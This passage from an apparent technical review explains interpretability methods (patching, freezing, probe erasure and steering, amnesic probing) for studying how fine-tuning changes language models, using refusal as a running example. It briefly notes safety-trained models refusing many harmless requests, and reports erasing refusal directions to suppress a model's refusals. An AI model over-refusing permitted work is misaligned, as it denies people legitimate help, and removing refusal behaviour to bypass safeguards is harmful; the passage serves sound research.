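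Laubrock swapped blocks of consecutive lower layers between the base and fine-tuned models. Replacing the first eight layers of the fine-tuned Apertus model with those of the base model raised $d'$ from −0.04 to 0.59, above the base model's 0.43. The reverse swap lowered the base model's $d'$ to −0.50, well below the fine-tuned model's. These changes are about 1.3 and 2.0 times the gap between the two original models, so the hybrid models had effects that neither original model had.

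As a control, Laubrock repeated the exchange on factual judgements that fine-tuning had barely affected. The hybrids stayed within 0.08 of the range between their two parent models, so combining layers does not disrupt every judgement. But the models were much better at the factual task, and small disturbances can matter more when performance is near chance. Laubrock concludes that the early weights are enough to carry the difference into the other model, but does not claim that the early layers compute it.

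### Freezing parts during training

Patching and weight restoration test how the finished model works. Freezing tests whether training can produce the behaviour without changing a particular part.

When one part of a model is frozen, training can change other parts to make up for it. For example, if layer 20 is frozen, layer 21 might learn what layer 20 would have learned. The table shows how patching, restoring and freezing could give different results for layer 20's MLP block.

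| What the original fine-tuning did | Patch in the block's base output | Restore the block's weights | Freeze the block and retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the block, and no other part can learn the same job | Refusals stop | Refusals stop | No refusals appear |
| Changed the block, although layer 21 could have learned the job | Refusals stop | Refusals stop | Refusals appear |
| Changed a head in layer 10, whose signal the block turns into refusal | Refusals stop | Refusals continue | Refusals appear |

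If the model doesn't learn to refuse when fine-tuned with part of it frozen, that part may have been essential, or the model may have had too few trainable weights to learn the task. To separate these explanations, the analyst can freeze random parts with the same number of weights and compare models that reach a similar training loss. Training only the chosen part shows whether changing it is enough to produce refusals. Each of these tests needs several training runs with different seeds, so freezing takes far more compute than patching.

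A milder alternative to freezing is to penalise changes. Loos and Eberle describe work by Zhao, Wu and colleagues on models that began to misbehave broadly after training on a narrow set of bad examples. A penalty that kept the cached keys and values at chat-template positions close to their base values reduced the broader misbehaviour. In models that had already been fine-tuned, replacing the cache at all positions before the user's query with the base model's restored good behaviour. Both results implicated the tokens surrounding the user's message.

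### Activations the model never produces

An intervention can put a network into a state that no input would produce, even if it only patches in values from real activations. For example, if a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$, combining the first coordinate of one activation with the second coordinate of another can give a point $1.41r$ from the centre, outside the disc.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use a small network to show how such an intervention can mislead. The network has three hidden units and separates class A from class B. Natural inputs activate only the first two units. To turn B into A, an analyst adds the difference between the two classes' average activations to each B example's activations. The network then answers A for both examples, as intended, but for one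 of them only because the third unit has become active. The experiment appears to confirm a pathway that the network never uses for that example.

Other departures are harmless. For example, if later layers respond only to an activation's sign, an unusual size doesn't change the output. But Grant and colleagues stress that whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim being tested. A departure that doesn't change the output could still undermine a claim about what happens in an intermediate layer.

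Their proposed remedy applies to methods that learn which directions to exchange. As these methods learn, a counterfactual latent loss penalises the distance between the patched activation and an average of natural activations with the intended properties. On simulated data, training on this loss instead of on behaviour reduced a measure of the departure from natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. In a language model with seven billion weights, adding a small amount of this loss also reduced the departure without lowering accuracy.

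The remedy does not distinguish harmful departures from harmless ones, and Grant and colleagues say that a hidden pathway may still become active even when the departure is smaller. It also doesn't help when the analyst copies a component's whole output, since that involves no learned directions. In cross-model patching, the analyst can instead check whether the patched residual stream is further from the recipient's natural activations than those activations usually are from one another. If it is, the result deserves less confidence.

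### Compensation by other components

When an intervention removes a component's contribution, later components may make up for part of it. Heimersheim and Nanda report that in one study, backup components replaced about 70 per cent of the lost contribution. If a component adds 2.0 to the refusal metric and later components replace 70 per cent of that, removing it lowers the metric by only 0.6. In the earlier example, the share lost would then be 0.2, even though the component normally provides two thirds of the difference.

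To detect this, the analyst can hold later components at their original outputs while removing the one under study. If the effect becomes much larger, those components were compensating. The analyst can also patch suspected backups together. If patching two components has a large effect together but only small effects separately, this suggests that each can compensate for the other.

Joint patches also test whether one component's effect depends on another's state. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, explain why separate patches can miss this. Suppose head A feeds head B. Patching A lets B recompute its output as usual, and patching B leaves A unchanged. Neither patch shows what happens when A changes and B takes a value it would not have computed from A.

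Kadu and colleagues used the connection between two components to predict what kind of interaction separate patches would tend to miss. They did this in 185 runs on three language models, and in 171 of them that interaction was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both components. But interactions can be small. In a well-studied GPT-2 circuit, changing an upstream head altered a downstream head's effect by only 2.62 per cent of its typical size in the median run. The effect was similarly stable on 24 new prompts, although Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

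### The choice of replacement

The measured effect also depends on what replaces a component. Suppose an MLP block in the fine-tuned model adds 2.2 to the refusal score on harmful prompts and 1.8 on harmless ones, while in the base model it adds 0.4 on harmful prompts. If no other component changes in response, four common replacements lower the score on harmful prompts by very different amounts.

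| Replacement | Value inserted | Fall in refusal score | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2.2 | The block's whole contribution |
| Average over equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts | 2.0 | 0.2 | What is specific to harmful prompts, relative to the average |
| Output on a matched harmless prompt | 1.8 | 0.4 | The response to harmfulness |
| Base model's output on the same prompt | 0.4 | 1.8 | The change due to fine-tuning |

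Fine-tuning raised the block's contribution by 1.8, and most of its current contribution also occurs on harmless prompts, so the block could help explain why safety training made models refuse so many harmless requests. An analyst who replaced the block's output only with its average would probably dismiss it. Zero is the hardest replacement to justify, because a component's output may never be close to zero in normal use. For claims about fine-tuning, the base model's output is the most direct comparison, and a matched harmless prompt can then show whether the change is specific to harm.

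## Testing whether a probe's direction affects the output

Replacing a component's whole output changes everything the component contributes, whether or not it concerns harmfulness. A probe allows a narrower test, because its weight vector specifies a single direction in the activations. Changing the activations only along that direction tests whether the output depends on the information the probe uses.

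### Erasing, flipping and steering

Let $h$ be a prompt's activation vector at one layer and $w$ the probe's weight vector, and suppose that the analyst has centred the activations so that the probe's boundary passes through zero. The probe's score is then $s = w\cdot h$. The smallest change that moves the score to a chosen value $v$ is

$$h' = h + \frac{v-s}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

Three choices of $v$ give three tests:

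- Erasure sets $v=0$, so that the probe gives every prompt the same score. The formula becomes $h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$, which projects the direction out of the activations.
- A flip, or counterfactual change, sets $v=-s$, so that a harmful prompt now reads as harmless.
- Steering raises every prompt's score by the same amount, which means adding a fixed multiple of $w$.

The remaining layers then run on $h'$, and the analyst measures the change in the refusal metric.

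*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used erasure to suppress refusals in a Gemma model with 62 layers. Each layer had its own difference-of-means direction, and a weight controlled how much of it to subtract. An automatic search over 500 trials chose 14 weights, one for each group of neighbouring layers. Choosing weights this way is sensible for making a model that rarely refuses, but as a test it would exaggerate the directions' importance unless the analyst measured the effect on prompts that the search had not used.

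The effect of a flip can be compared with the effect of changing the input itself. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, shifts an activation until the probe outputs the value it would give for a changed input, then compares the outcome with the one that input actually produces. For refusal, flipping the activation for "How can I kill a person?" should bring the refusal score close to the score for the Python question.

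### Why the best probe can be the wrong direction

Suppose four prompts differ in harmfulness and length. A long prompt adds 2 to both columns of the activations, and a short one subtracts 2 from both. A harmful prompt adds 1 to the first column only, and a harmless one subtracts 1 from it.

| Prompt | Original activations | After erasing $(1,-1)$ | After erasing $(1,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, long | (3, 2) | (2.5, 2.5) | (0, 2) |
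| Harmful, short | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, −2) |
| Harmless, long | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 2) |
| Harmless, short | (−3, −2) | (−2.5, −2.5) | (0, −2) |

The probe $w=(1,-1)$ classifies every prompt correctly. It subtracts the second column from the first, which cancels out length and leaves a score of 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. The long harmful prompt, (3, 2), scores 3 − 2 = 1. Since $\lVert w\rVert^2 = 2$, erasing the probe's direction subtracts half of $w$ and gives (2.5, 2.5).

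The old probe now fails completely, but a probe retrained on either column still has an AUC of 0.75. Erasing that probe's direction too would leave only zeros, which would also remove the information about length. The difference-of-means direction, $(1,0)$, is a worse probe, with an AUC of 0.75 on the original activations, but erasing it makes the activations for harmful and harmless prompts identical in one step and keeps the information about length.

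Which direction steers better depends on what the later layers do. The next table shows how a push of length 1 changes the refusal score in three possible networks.

| Refusal score | Push along difference of means | Push along perfect probe |
|---|---|---|
| Column 1 | +1 | +0.71 |
| Column 1 minus column 2 | +1 | +1.41 |
| Column 2 | 0 | −0.71 |

The third network refuses long prompts, whether or not they are harmful. Steering along the harmfulness probe still changes its refusals, because the probe uses the second column to cancel out length. An analyst who saw only this effect might wrongly conclude that the network bases its refusals on harmfulness.

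Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this conflict in three instruction-tuned models from different families. They built a range of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the class averages and $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the activations within each class. A small $\lambda$ corrects for columns that vary together, and in the four-prompt example it gives $(1,-1)$. A large $\lambda$ gives the difference of means. To keep the comparison fair, they chose strengths at which every direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

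For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But in all six combinations of model and concept, the direction that steered best was closer to the difference of means than the best probe's direction was. On truthfulness, the best probe's direction had 21 to 64 per cent of the difference of means' effect. On sentiment, the two had about the same effect, and some directions between them had a stronger one. Most of that advantage disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering.

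Probes with the same accuracy can differ in how much their directions affect the output. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe retrained on activations from before a rescaling step was as accurate as the original but had half the causal effect.

A direction is worth testing even if the output layer doesn't translate it into refusal words. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) argues that adding a vector works to the extent that the model's output layer translates the vector into the intended token. That may hold near the output, but it fails for vectors that change what later layers compute. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), vectors added at early layers made models carry out tasks even when applying the output layer to the intermediate activations gave no sign of the answer.

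### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) turned erasure into a general test of whether a model uses a property. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property from BERT's activations, then projected out the directions the classifier used. They repeated this on the remaining activations until a new classifier was at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words.

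Removing hundreds of directions could damage any model, so they also removed the same number of random directions. The table gives last-layer results with the words visible to the model. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94 per cent of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, targeted removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
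| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Elazar and colleagues concluded that probe accuracy does not track a property's importance to the model. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the drop in word accuracy is −0.09 (p = 0.87). However, the more directions were removed for a property, the larger the drop, without exception. If we subtract the damage from random removal, the correlation rises to about 0.58, which with six properties is still compatible with no relationship. The phrase boundaries are better evidence for the conclusion, because probes found them far more often than guessing would, but removing them did no harm.

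Even that result applies only to the last layer, since BERT may have used phrase boundaries earlier. But if a property is erased early, later layers can rebuild it. When Elazar and colleagues erased the coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

The iterative procedure is also imprecise. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties. For dependency, targeted removal cut word accuracy to 8.7 per cent, but removing 779 random directions cut it to 4.7 per cent. Random removal also lowered accuracy more than targeted removal for fine-grained part of speech, so these runs gave no evidence that BERT used either property.

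They then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average and the average of the rest. For dependency, this removed 41 directions instead of 779. Word accuracy fell by 15 points for dependency, 29 for the fine part of speech and 7 for the coarse one, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 0.3 points. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, gave similar results. BERT seems to use these properties, but the original 87-point drop for dependency greatly overstated how much. As in the four-prompt example, removing the probes' directions had also removed a lot of unrelated information. Kumar and colleagues had also demonstrated this danger.

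### How complete and selective an intervention is

Before interpreting a change in the output, the analyst needs to know whether the intervention changed the intended property and left other properties alone. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measured both using validation probes trained on different data from the probes that guided the intervention.

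Completeness compares the validation probe's output after the intervention, $\hat P$, with the intended output $P^*$. For a flip, $P^*$ gives the new value a probability of 1. For removal, it gives each of the property's $k$ values the same probability. With $\delta$ as the total variation distance, which for a two-valued property is the difference between the two probabilities of either value,

$$C_{\text{flip}} = 1-\delta(\hat P,P^*),\qquad C_{\text{removal}} = 1-\frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat P,P^*)$$

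If the validation probe assigns "plural" a probability of 0.9 after a flip to "plural", completeness is 0.9. If it assigns "singular" a probability of 0.8 after removal, when the target was 0.5, completeness is 1 − 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.4.

Selectivity applies the same distance to a property that should not have changed. If $P_j$ and $\hat P_j$ are the validation probe's outputs for that property before and after, and $m$ is the largest possible distance from $P_j$, then

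$$S = 1-\frac{\delta(\hat P_j,P_j)}{m},\qquad R=\frac{2CS}{C+S}$$

where $R$, the reliability, is low whenever either score is low. Doing nothing at all is perfectly selective but has low completeness.

Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, which had to choose between verb forms such as "lock" and "locks". The target property was whether the subject was singular or plural. The other property was whether a second noun, just before the verb, was singular or plural. The table gives each method's scores at its most reliable setting in the last layer.

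| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear flip | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear flip | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear flip | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear flip | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

INLP is the iterative procedure from amnesic probing. AlterRep uses the same classifiers, but it pushes each activation to the chosen side of their boundaries instead of removing the activation's components along the classifiers' directions. The three nonlinear methods, which follow the gradient of a small neural network probe, were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 of BERT, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. A linear direction may therefore be a poor description of a property in the middle of a network,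 even where a linear probe predicts the property accurately. More reliable interventions also tended to change BERT's verb predictions more.

Removal may appear weak because the property is still there, or because the validation probe responds badly to activations unlike any it was trained on. Canby and colleagues favour the second explanation, noting that no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. If they are right, a retrained probe might find nothing left, as Dobrzeniecka and colleagues nearly found after mean projection. But the model's later layers never trained on erased activations either, so they may also respond badly. For refusal, where matched harmless prompts exist, this is a reason to flip the property rather than erase it. The ranking of methods comes from one small model and one grammatical task, so it may not hold for other models or tasks.

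### A null result across pretraining

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, compared reading and steering in six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight pretraining checkpoints each. Probes for the right answer on simple controlled tasks had an AUC of at least 0.990 at every size from step 1,000 onwards. Adding the probe's direction to the activations was indistinguishable in effect from adding random directions in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint.

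Four of the other five were negative, all in the first 2,000 steps, and one was positive. About two of 48 would fall outside the null range by chance. Xun interprets the pattern to mean that models represent information long before it affects their outputs.

The early checkpoints are weak evidence for a lag, because the models could hardly do the tasks. At step 1,000 the 12-billion-weight model's own answer scores had an AUC of 0.524, so there was almost no behaviour for the direction to drive. A probe that is nearly perfect at that stage may be detecting the wording of the prompts. The final checkpoints are more informative, because the three largest models had reached AUCs of 0.90 to 0.97 and steering still had no detectable effect.

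The significance of that null result depends on the size of the push. Xun added a vector of length 1. In the largest model, the typical size of the activations' component along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 at the first checkpoint to 2.16 at the last, so the push went from 26 times that component to a little under half of it. By this measure the push was not trivially small. But the largest effect of pushing along the probe's direction was 0.016 logits, and the typical effect of a random push in the two largest models was also only about 0.03. The experiment therefore did not show that a push of this length, in any direction, could change an answer. Xun also reports flat results at other strengths, but does not give those strengths or the full length of the activation vectors. Sadeghi and Becker set their pushes as a share of that length, and compared directions in two of their models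 at around 10 per cent.

The late results are therefore reasonable evidence that small changes along these directions had little effect. The models could still have used the information through another direction, as happened in the truthfulness experiments. All the checkpoints come from pretraining, so the results don't provide direct evidence about the effects of fine-tuning.

### Erasing safety probes

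In a smaller set of experiments from 2026, an independent researcher tested the directions found by probes for refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Adding or subtracting these directions changed behaviour in every case, but erasing them often did not. The better type of probe differed between models.

| Model and behaviour | Erasing difference of means | Erasing logistic regression |
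|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Behaviour fell | Behaviour fell |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Behaviour rose by 3 points | Behaviour fell |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | Behaviour fell | No clear effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | No reduction | No reduction at 3 of 4 checkpoints |

In Gemma-2, removing the largest source of within-class variation before computing the difference of means turned the 3-point rise into a 17-point fall. The plain direction had evidently captured a difference between the two sets of prompts that did not drive refusal. So the difference of means is not always the safer choice, despite its advantage in steering. The evidence covers only two behaviours and a handful of models, but it shows that steering with a direction can work even when erasing it does not.

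### Interpreting a positive or null result

A positive result should at least be compared with the effect of random directions. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a direction drawn uniformly at random may be one that the model hardly uses. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) recommends instead using the difference between two random activations, either real ones or artificial ones with the same covariance.

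The analyst should also add the direction to the activations and subtract it, in separate runs. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found that steering along a direction for correct answers had similar effects with either sign, and only on a few borderline questions. Those effects depended on the size of the change rather than its direction. Very large changes are also suspect because they can produce activations that no prompt would.

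| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Steering changes refusals, but erasure does not | The direction can influence refusal | The model may not normally rely on it, or later layers may have rebuilt the signal |
| Erasure lowers refusals more than matched random erasure | Refusals depend on something along this direction at this layer | That something may be alarming wording, not harmfulness |
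| A flip brings the score close to that of the matched harmless prompt | The direction carries most of the difference that matters between the two prompts | The result may not hold for other topics or jailbreaks |
| None of the three has an effect | At most, that refusal does not depend on this direction at this layer | Harmfulness may act through another direction, another layer or a nonlinear code |

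The last row holds only if the test could have detected an effect. The model must refuse some of the prompts, and adding a different vector of the same length to its activations should change its refusals. For erasure, a retrained probe should fail at the edited layer and at later layers.

### Running the test on both models

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) provide a good template in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. They studied backtracking, in which a model stops partway through its reasoning and tries another approach. They ran the same written reasoning through Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek's distilled version of that model, computed a difference-of-means direction from each model at layer 10, and added each direction to both models.

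The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Both made the distilled model write words such as "wait" more often, but neither did so in the base model. Since the base model's direction worked in the distilled model, the later layers must have begun to respond to a signal the base model already had. Random noise also increased backtracking, but by much less. The direction was a poor probe for backtracking, and steering with it worked only at moderate strengths, so Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals behind the behaviour.

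For refusal, the same four combinations can distinguish a stronger signal from a stronger response to it. In an invented example, the base model's averages for harmful and harmless prompts are 2 units apart along the direction, and each unit adds 0.1 to the refusal score. In the fine-tuned model, the averages are 2.5 units apart and each unit adds 0.8. The direction's contribution to the difference in refusal score between harmful and harmless prompts therefore rises from 0.2 to 2.0.

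The greater distance alone would have raised it only to 0.25, and the stronger response alone to 1.6, so most of the change is in the later layers. This calculation assumes that the refusal score rises steadily with the push, so the analyst should test several strengths up to the natural distance between the averages.

Steering strengths should be in the same units in both models, and the analyst should also check how much each intervention disturbs predictions on ordinary text. Computing a separate direction in each model is worthwhile even if the base model's probe still works after fine-tuning. In 11 of 12 cases where Sadeghi and Becker moved directions between unrelated models, the difference of means kept a smaller share of its steering effect than probes kept of their accuracy. Some of that loss may come from the maps needed to move directions between those models, but a good AUC for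 a transferred probe does not guarantee that its direction still has the same effect.

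## Studies that measured both change and causal effect

Ranking layers by how much fine-tuning changed them helps an analyst choose where to intervene only if large changes tend to have large effects. A few studies have measured both in the same models. In image classifiers, the layers that changed most also mattered most for the change in behaviour. In a text encoder, the size of the changes matched the size of their effects only after the researchers allowed for the change that any training causes. In the largest comparison of language models, the layers that changed most were often not the ones with the most important components, but the evidence for this is indirect.

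### Four language models and six datasets

The largest comparison is *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, by Li, Sen and colleagues. They fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 Small (124 million weights), Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B. They made six versions of each model: two for judging the sentiment of reviews, two for answering questions about a passage, and two for translating English into French.

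They measured change with CKA and also with attention patterns. At each token position, an attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over the positions it can read, so an analyst can treat the weights as probabilities. Li and colleagues calculated the KL divergence between the base model's weights and the fine-tuned model's, then averaged it over positions, texts and the $H$ heads in a layer:

$$\Delta A_\ell=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\overline{\mathrm{KL}\left(A^{\text{base}}_{\ell,h}\,\Vert\,A^{\text{fine-tuned}}_{\ell,h}\right)}$$

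To measure importance they used edge attribution patching, which applies attribution patching to the connections, or edges, between components. It compares a normal input with a corrupted one that lacks the information needed for the task. For sentiment, they masked the telling words, such as "tedious" in "a sometimes tedious film". For question answering they masked the answer in the passage, and for translation they masked every English word. The score of an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is

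$$S_{u\to v}=\left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta a_v\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}\right]\right|$$

where $\Delta a_v$ is the change in $v$'s input when $u$ responds to the corrupted text, and $m$ is the logit of the right answer minus that of the best wrong one. They kept the 400 highest-scoring edges and added up the scores in each layer.

As noted earlier, CKA fell most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. Importance was concentrated in a few layers that often did not match those whose attention had changed most. The measure of concentration was normalised entropy,

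$$\tilde H=-\frac{1}{\log L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}p_\ell\log p_\ell$$

where $p_\ell$ is layer $\ell$'s share of the total and $L$ is the number of layers. It equals 1 if all layers have equal shares and 0 if one layer has everything. For importance it ranged from 0.40 to 0.74. In a 16-layer model, an even spread over three to eight layers would give the same values. Changes in attention were spread more evenly.

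Part of this concentration comes from the method, because only 400 edges count towards importance, while every head counts towards the change in attention. Importance can also be concentrated in a few layers and still involve many components. In GPT-2 Small, the top 400 edges involved 80 to 109 of the 144 attention heads, depending on the dataset. In Llama-2-7B, they involved 88 to 270 of 1,024.

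The amount of change also differed between models. The average KL divergence was about 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B but no more than about 1 in Llama-2-7B. The smaller model trained for more passes over the data, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

### Checking the important edges

Attribution patching is an approximation, so Li and colleagues tested the top 400 edges with real patches. They replaced each edge's value with the one from the corrupted run and measured the drop in task performance. As a control, they did the same with 400 random edges, averaging over 20 draws. The ranges cover the four models.

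| Task | Drop after patching the top 400 edges | Drop after patching 400 random edges |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (Yelp) | 81–85% | 58–61% |
| Question answering (SQuAD) | 80–86% | 52–55% |
| Translation (KDE4) | 79–84% | 44–67% |

The top edges did more damage in all 12 cases, by 13 to 38 percentage points. In a separate test, the models kept at least 90 per cent of their performance with only the top 400 edges left. Together, these results are good evidence that the ranking picks out edges the tasks depend on.

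However, patching 400 random edges cut performance by 52 to 58 per cent, which is surprisingly large. In Llama-2-7B, each of the 1,024 heads and 32 MLP blocks can feed every later component, so there are more than half a million edges, and 400 is less than 0.1 per cent of them. The task scores may be sensitive to almost any disturbance of this kind. A stricter control would have used random edges matched to the top 400 by depth and component type.

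### Weak points in the comparison

Li and colleagues describe the amount of change as "only weakly correlated" with importance, but they do not report a correlation across layers. They base this description on comparing charts of the two quantities. The correlations they do report are for other questions, such as whether the ranking of edges depends on the word used for masking (it mostly does not, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.72).

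Each of the 24 combinations of model and dataset could have yielded a rank correlation between change and importance. The correlation from a single model would still be weak evidence, because with 12 layers, as in GPT-2 Small, it has to reach about 0.59 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. A moderate relationship could easily look like no relationship on a chart.

The two quantities also cover different parts of the model, since the importance scores include MLP blocks and the attention measure does not. MLP blocks were over-represented among the top edges relative to their number. A layer with an important MLP block could therefore have a high importance score even if its attention changed little. CKA covers every component but also picks up changes carried in from previous layers.

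A more basic limitation is that Li and colleagues measured importance only within the fine-tuned model. Suppose head A adds 3.0 to the right answer's score in the base model and 3.2 in the fine-tuned model, while MLP block B adds 0.2 and then 1.5. Their method would rank A first, although B accounts for 1.3 points of the improvement and A for only 0.2. The experiment therefore shows which edges the fine-tuned model needs for the task, but not which of fine-tuning's changes improved its performance. Patching base activations into the fine-tuned model would address that.

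Li and colleagues also report "probing" results, but they used the logit lens rather than trained probes. The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to the activations of an earlier layer and checks whether the right answer comes out. After fine-tuning, the later layers gave better answers, which they interpret as more task information in each layer. The same improvement could occur if the information was already there and fine-tuning only rotated it towards directions that the output layer uses, in which case a trained probe might have been equally accurate before and after. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether changes in decodability match importance.

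### Freezing the components that two tasks share

Li and colleagues came closer to a causal test of fine-tuning when they studied interference between tasks. Fine-tuning on one task usually harmed performance on a different kind of task, and the harm tended to be greater when the two tasks shared more of their important edges.

Training on one dataset can help or harm performance on another that shares many of its top edges. In GPT-2 Small, Yelp and the other sentiment dataset shared 45 per cent of their top edges, and training on Yelp raised performance on the other dataset by 47 per cent. Yelp and one of the translation datasets shared almost as many, 43 per cent, but training on Yelp lowered translation performance by 23 per cent.

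Li and colleagues froze the shared components and repeated the fine-tuning to test whether changes to those components had caused the harm. The table gives the relative improvement over full fine-tuning on the second task.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Question answering | 41.93% | 83.82% |
| Sentiment | Translation | 7.91% | 77.99% |
| Question answering | Translation | 45.74% | 84.34% |
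| Translation | Question answering | 3.54% | 44.47% |
| Translation | Sentiment | – | 2.05% |

Performance improved in all nine cases, but the percentage gains are relative to scores that fine-tuning had already lowered, sometimes drastically. After full fine-tuning on SST-2, the other sentiment dataset, Qwen2-0.5B kept 12 per cent of its original score on KDE4. A relative gain of 78 per cent would raise that to 21 per cent of the original, so most of the loss would remain.

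The gains could also come simply from freezing a large part of the model. This limits how far training can move the model, which should reduce interference whichever components are frozen. Li and colleagues compared the frozen models only with full fine-tuning and did not try freezing an equal number of randomly chosen components.

### Forgetting in image classifiers

Change and causal effect agreed much more closely in an earlier study of forgetting. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained image classifiers of three designs on five classes of CIFAR-10 photographs and then on the other five. Each set of five classes had its own output layer. Accuracy on the first five classes dropped sharply during the second round of training.

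CKA between the networks before and after the second task was high in the lower layers and much lower near the output. Two interventions supported the idea that the upper layers were responsible:

- When the researchers froze the lowest layers during the second task, the networks still learned it about as well.
- When they reset the highest layers to their weights from before the second task, accuracy on the first task rose substantially. Resetting the same number of lowest layers helped less.

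The reset is the more relevant test because it measures forgetting directly. The freezing experiment measured accuracy on the second task, so it shows that learning the new classes did not require changes in the lowest layers. However, the reset may underestimate the role of the lower layers, since the restored layers pass their output to upper layers that have adapted to different input.

Ramasesh and colleagues also trained a new linear classifier on the networks' internal activations after the second task, to see how much information about the first task was left.

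| Network | Accuracy before second task | Accuracy after | New linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 86.9% | 47.5% | 80.2% |
| ResNet | 77.1% | 59.2% | 75.9% |
| VGG | 79.7% | 58.8% | 79.0% |

The new classifier recovered 83 to 96 per cent of the lost accuracy. The same kind of classifier on an untrained network reached only 42 to 54 per cent, so the large number of activations cannot explain the result. The new classifier also relied more on earlier layers than one trained before the forgetting. Most of the information had survived, but the changed upper layers no longer used it to produce the right answer. A probe alone would have missed the damage, but CKA and the resets both indicated where it was.

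Even in this setting, a large change does not have to cause forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues analysed a simplified network in which only the final layer keeps learning. Let $g(x)$ be the fixed activations that feed this layer for image $x$. A training step on a new image $x'$ changes the output for an old image $x$ in proportion to

$$g(x)\cdot g(x')$$

If the two vectors are at right angles, the output for the old image stays the same however much the weights change. The researchers rotated the second task's activations to create this situation, and the network forgot nothing even though its final-layer weights changed a great deal. Comparing the final layer's outputs on the old images would have shown this, while comparing weights would have suggested forgetting.

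### A small change with a large effect

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour through very few neurons. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on artificial strings of letters. One task was to count how often a given letter appeared. During pretraining, the models almost always counted the letter "a". The researchers then fine-tuned them to count "b" in strings where "b" usually or always appeared exactly once more than "a", so a model could do well by counting "a" and adding one.

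After fine-tuning, the models quickly lost the ability to report the number of "a"s. Jain and colleagues then tested in two ways whether the old ability remained. Using linear probes, they could usually still recover the number of "a"s from the residual stream, with accuracy rising through the layers much as it had before fine-tuning. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored performance on the old task and lowered it on the new one. They call such a small addition to an existing ability a "wrapper".

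Jain and colleagues chose the neurons by how much removing them would help the old task, so some improvement was expected. It is more informative that removing only a few was enough, and that the new skill got worse at the same time. In this case, the probes correctly indicated that the old computation had survived, but they did not show why the behaviour had changed. The study did not use CKA. A change confined to a few neurons could easily leave CKA close to 1 if those neurons accounted for little of the variance.

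The result was clearest when the fine-tuning learning rate was 100 times lower than the pretraining rate. When it was only 10 times lower, probes for the number of "a"s became less accurate if pretraining had included very few examples of counting "b".

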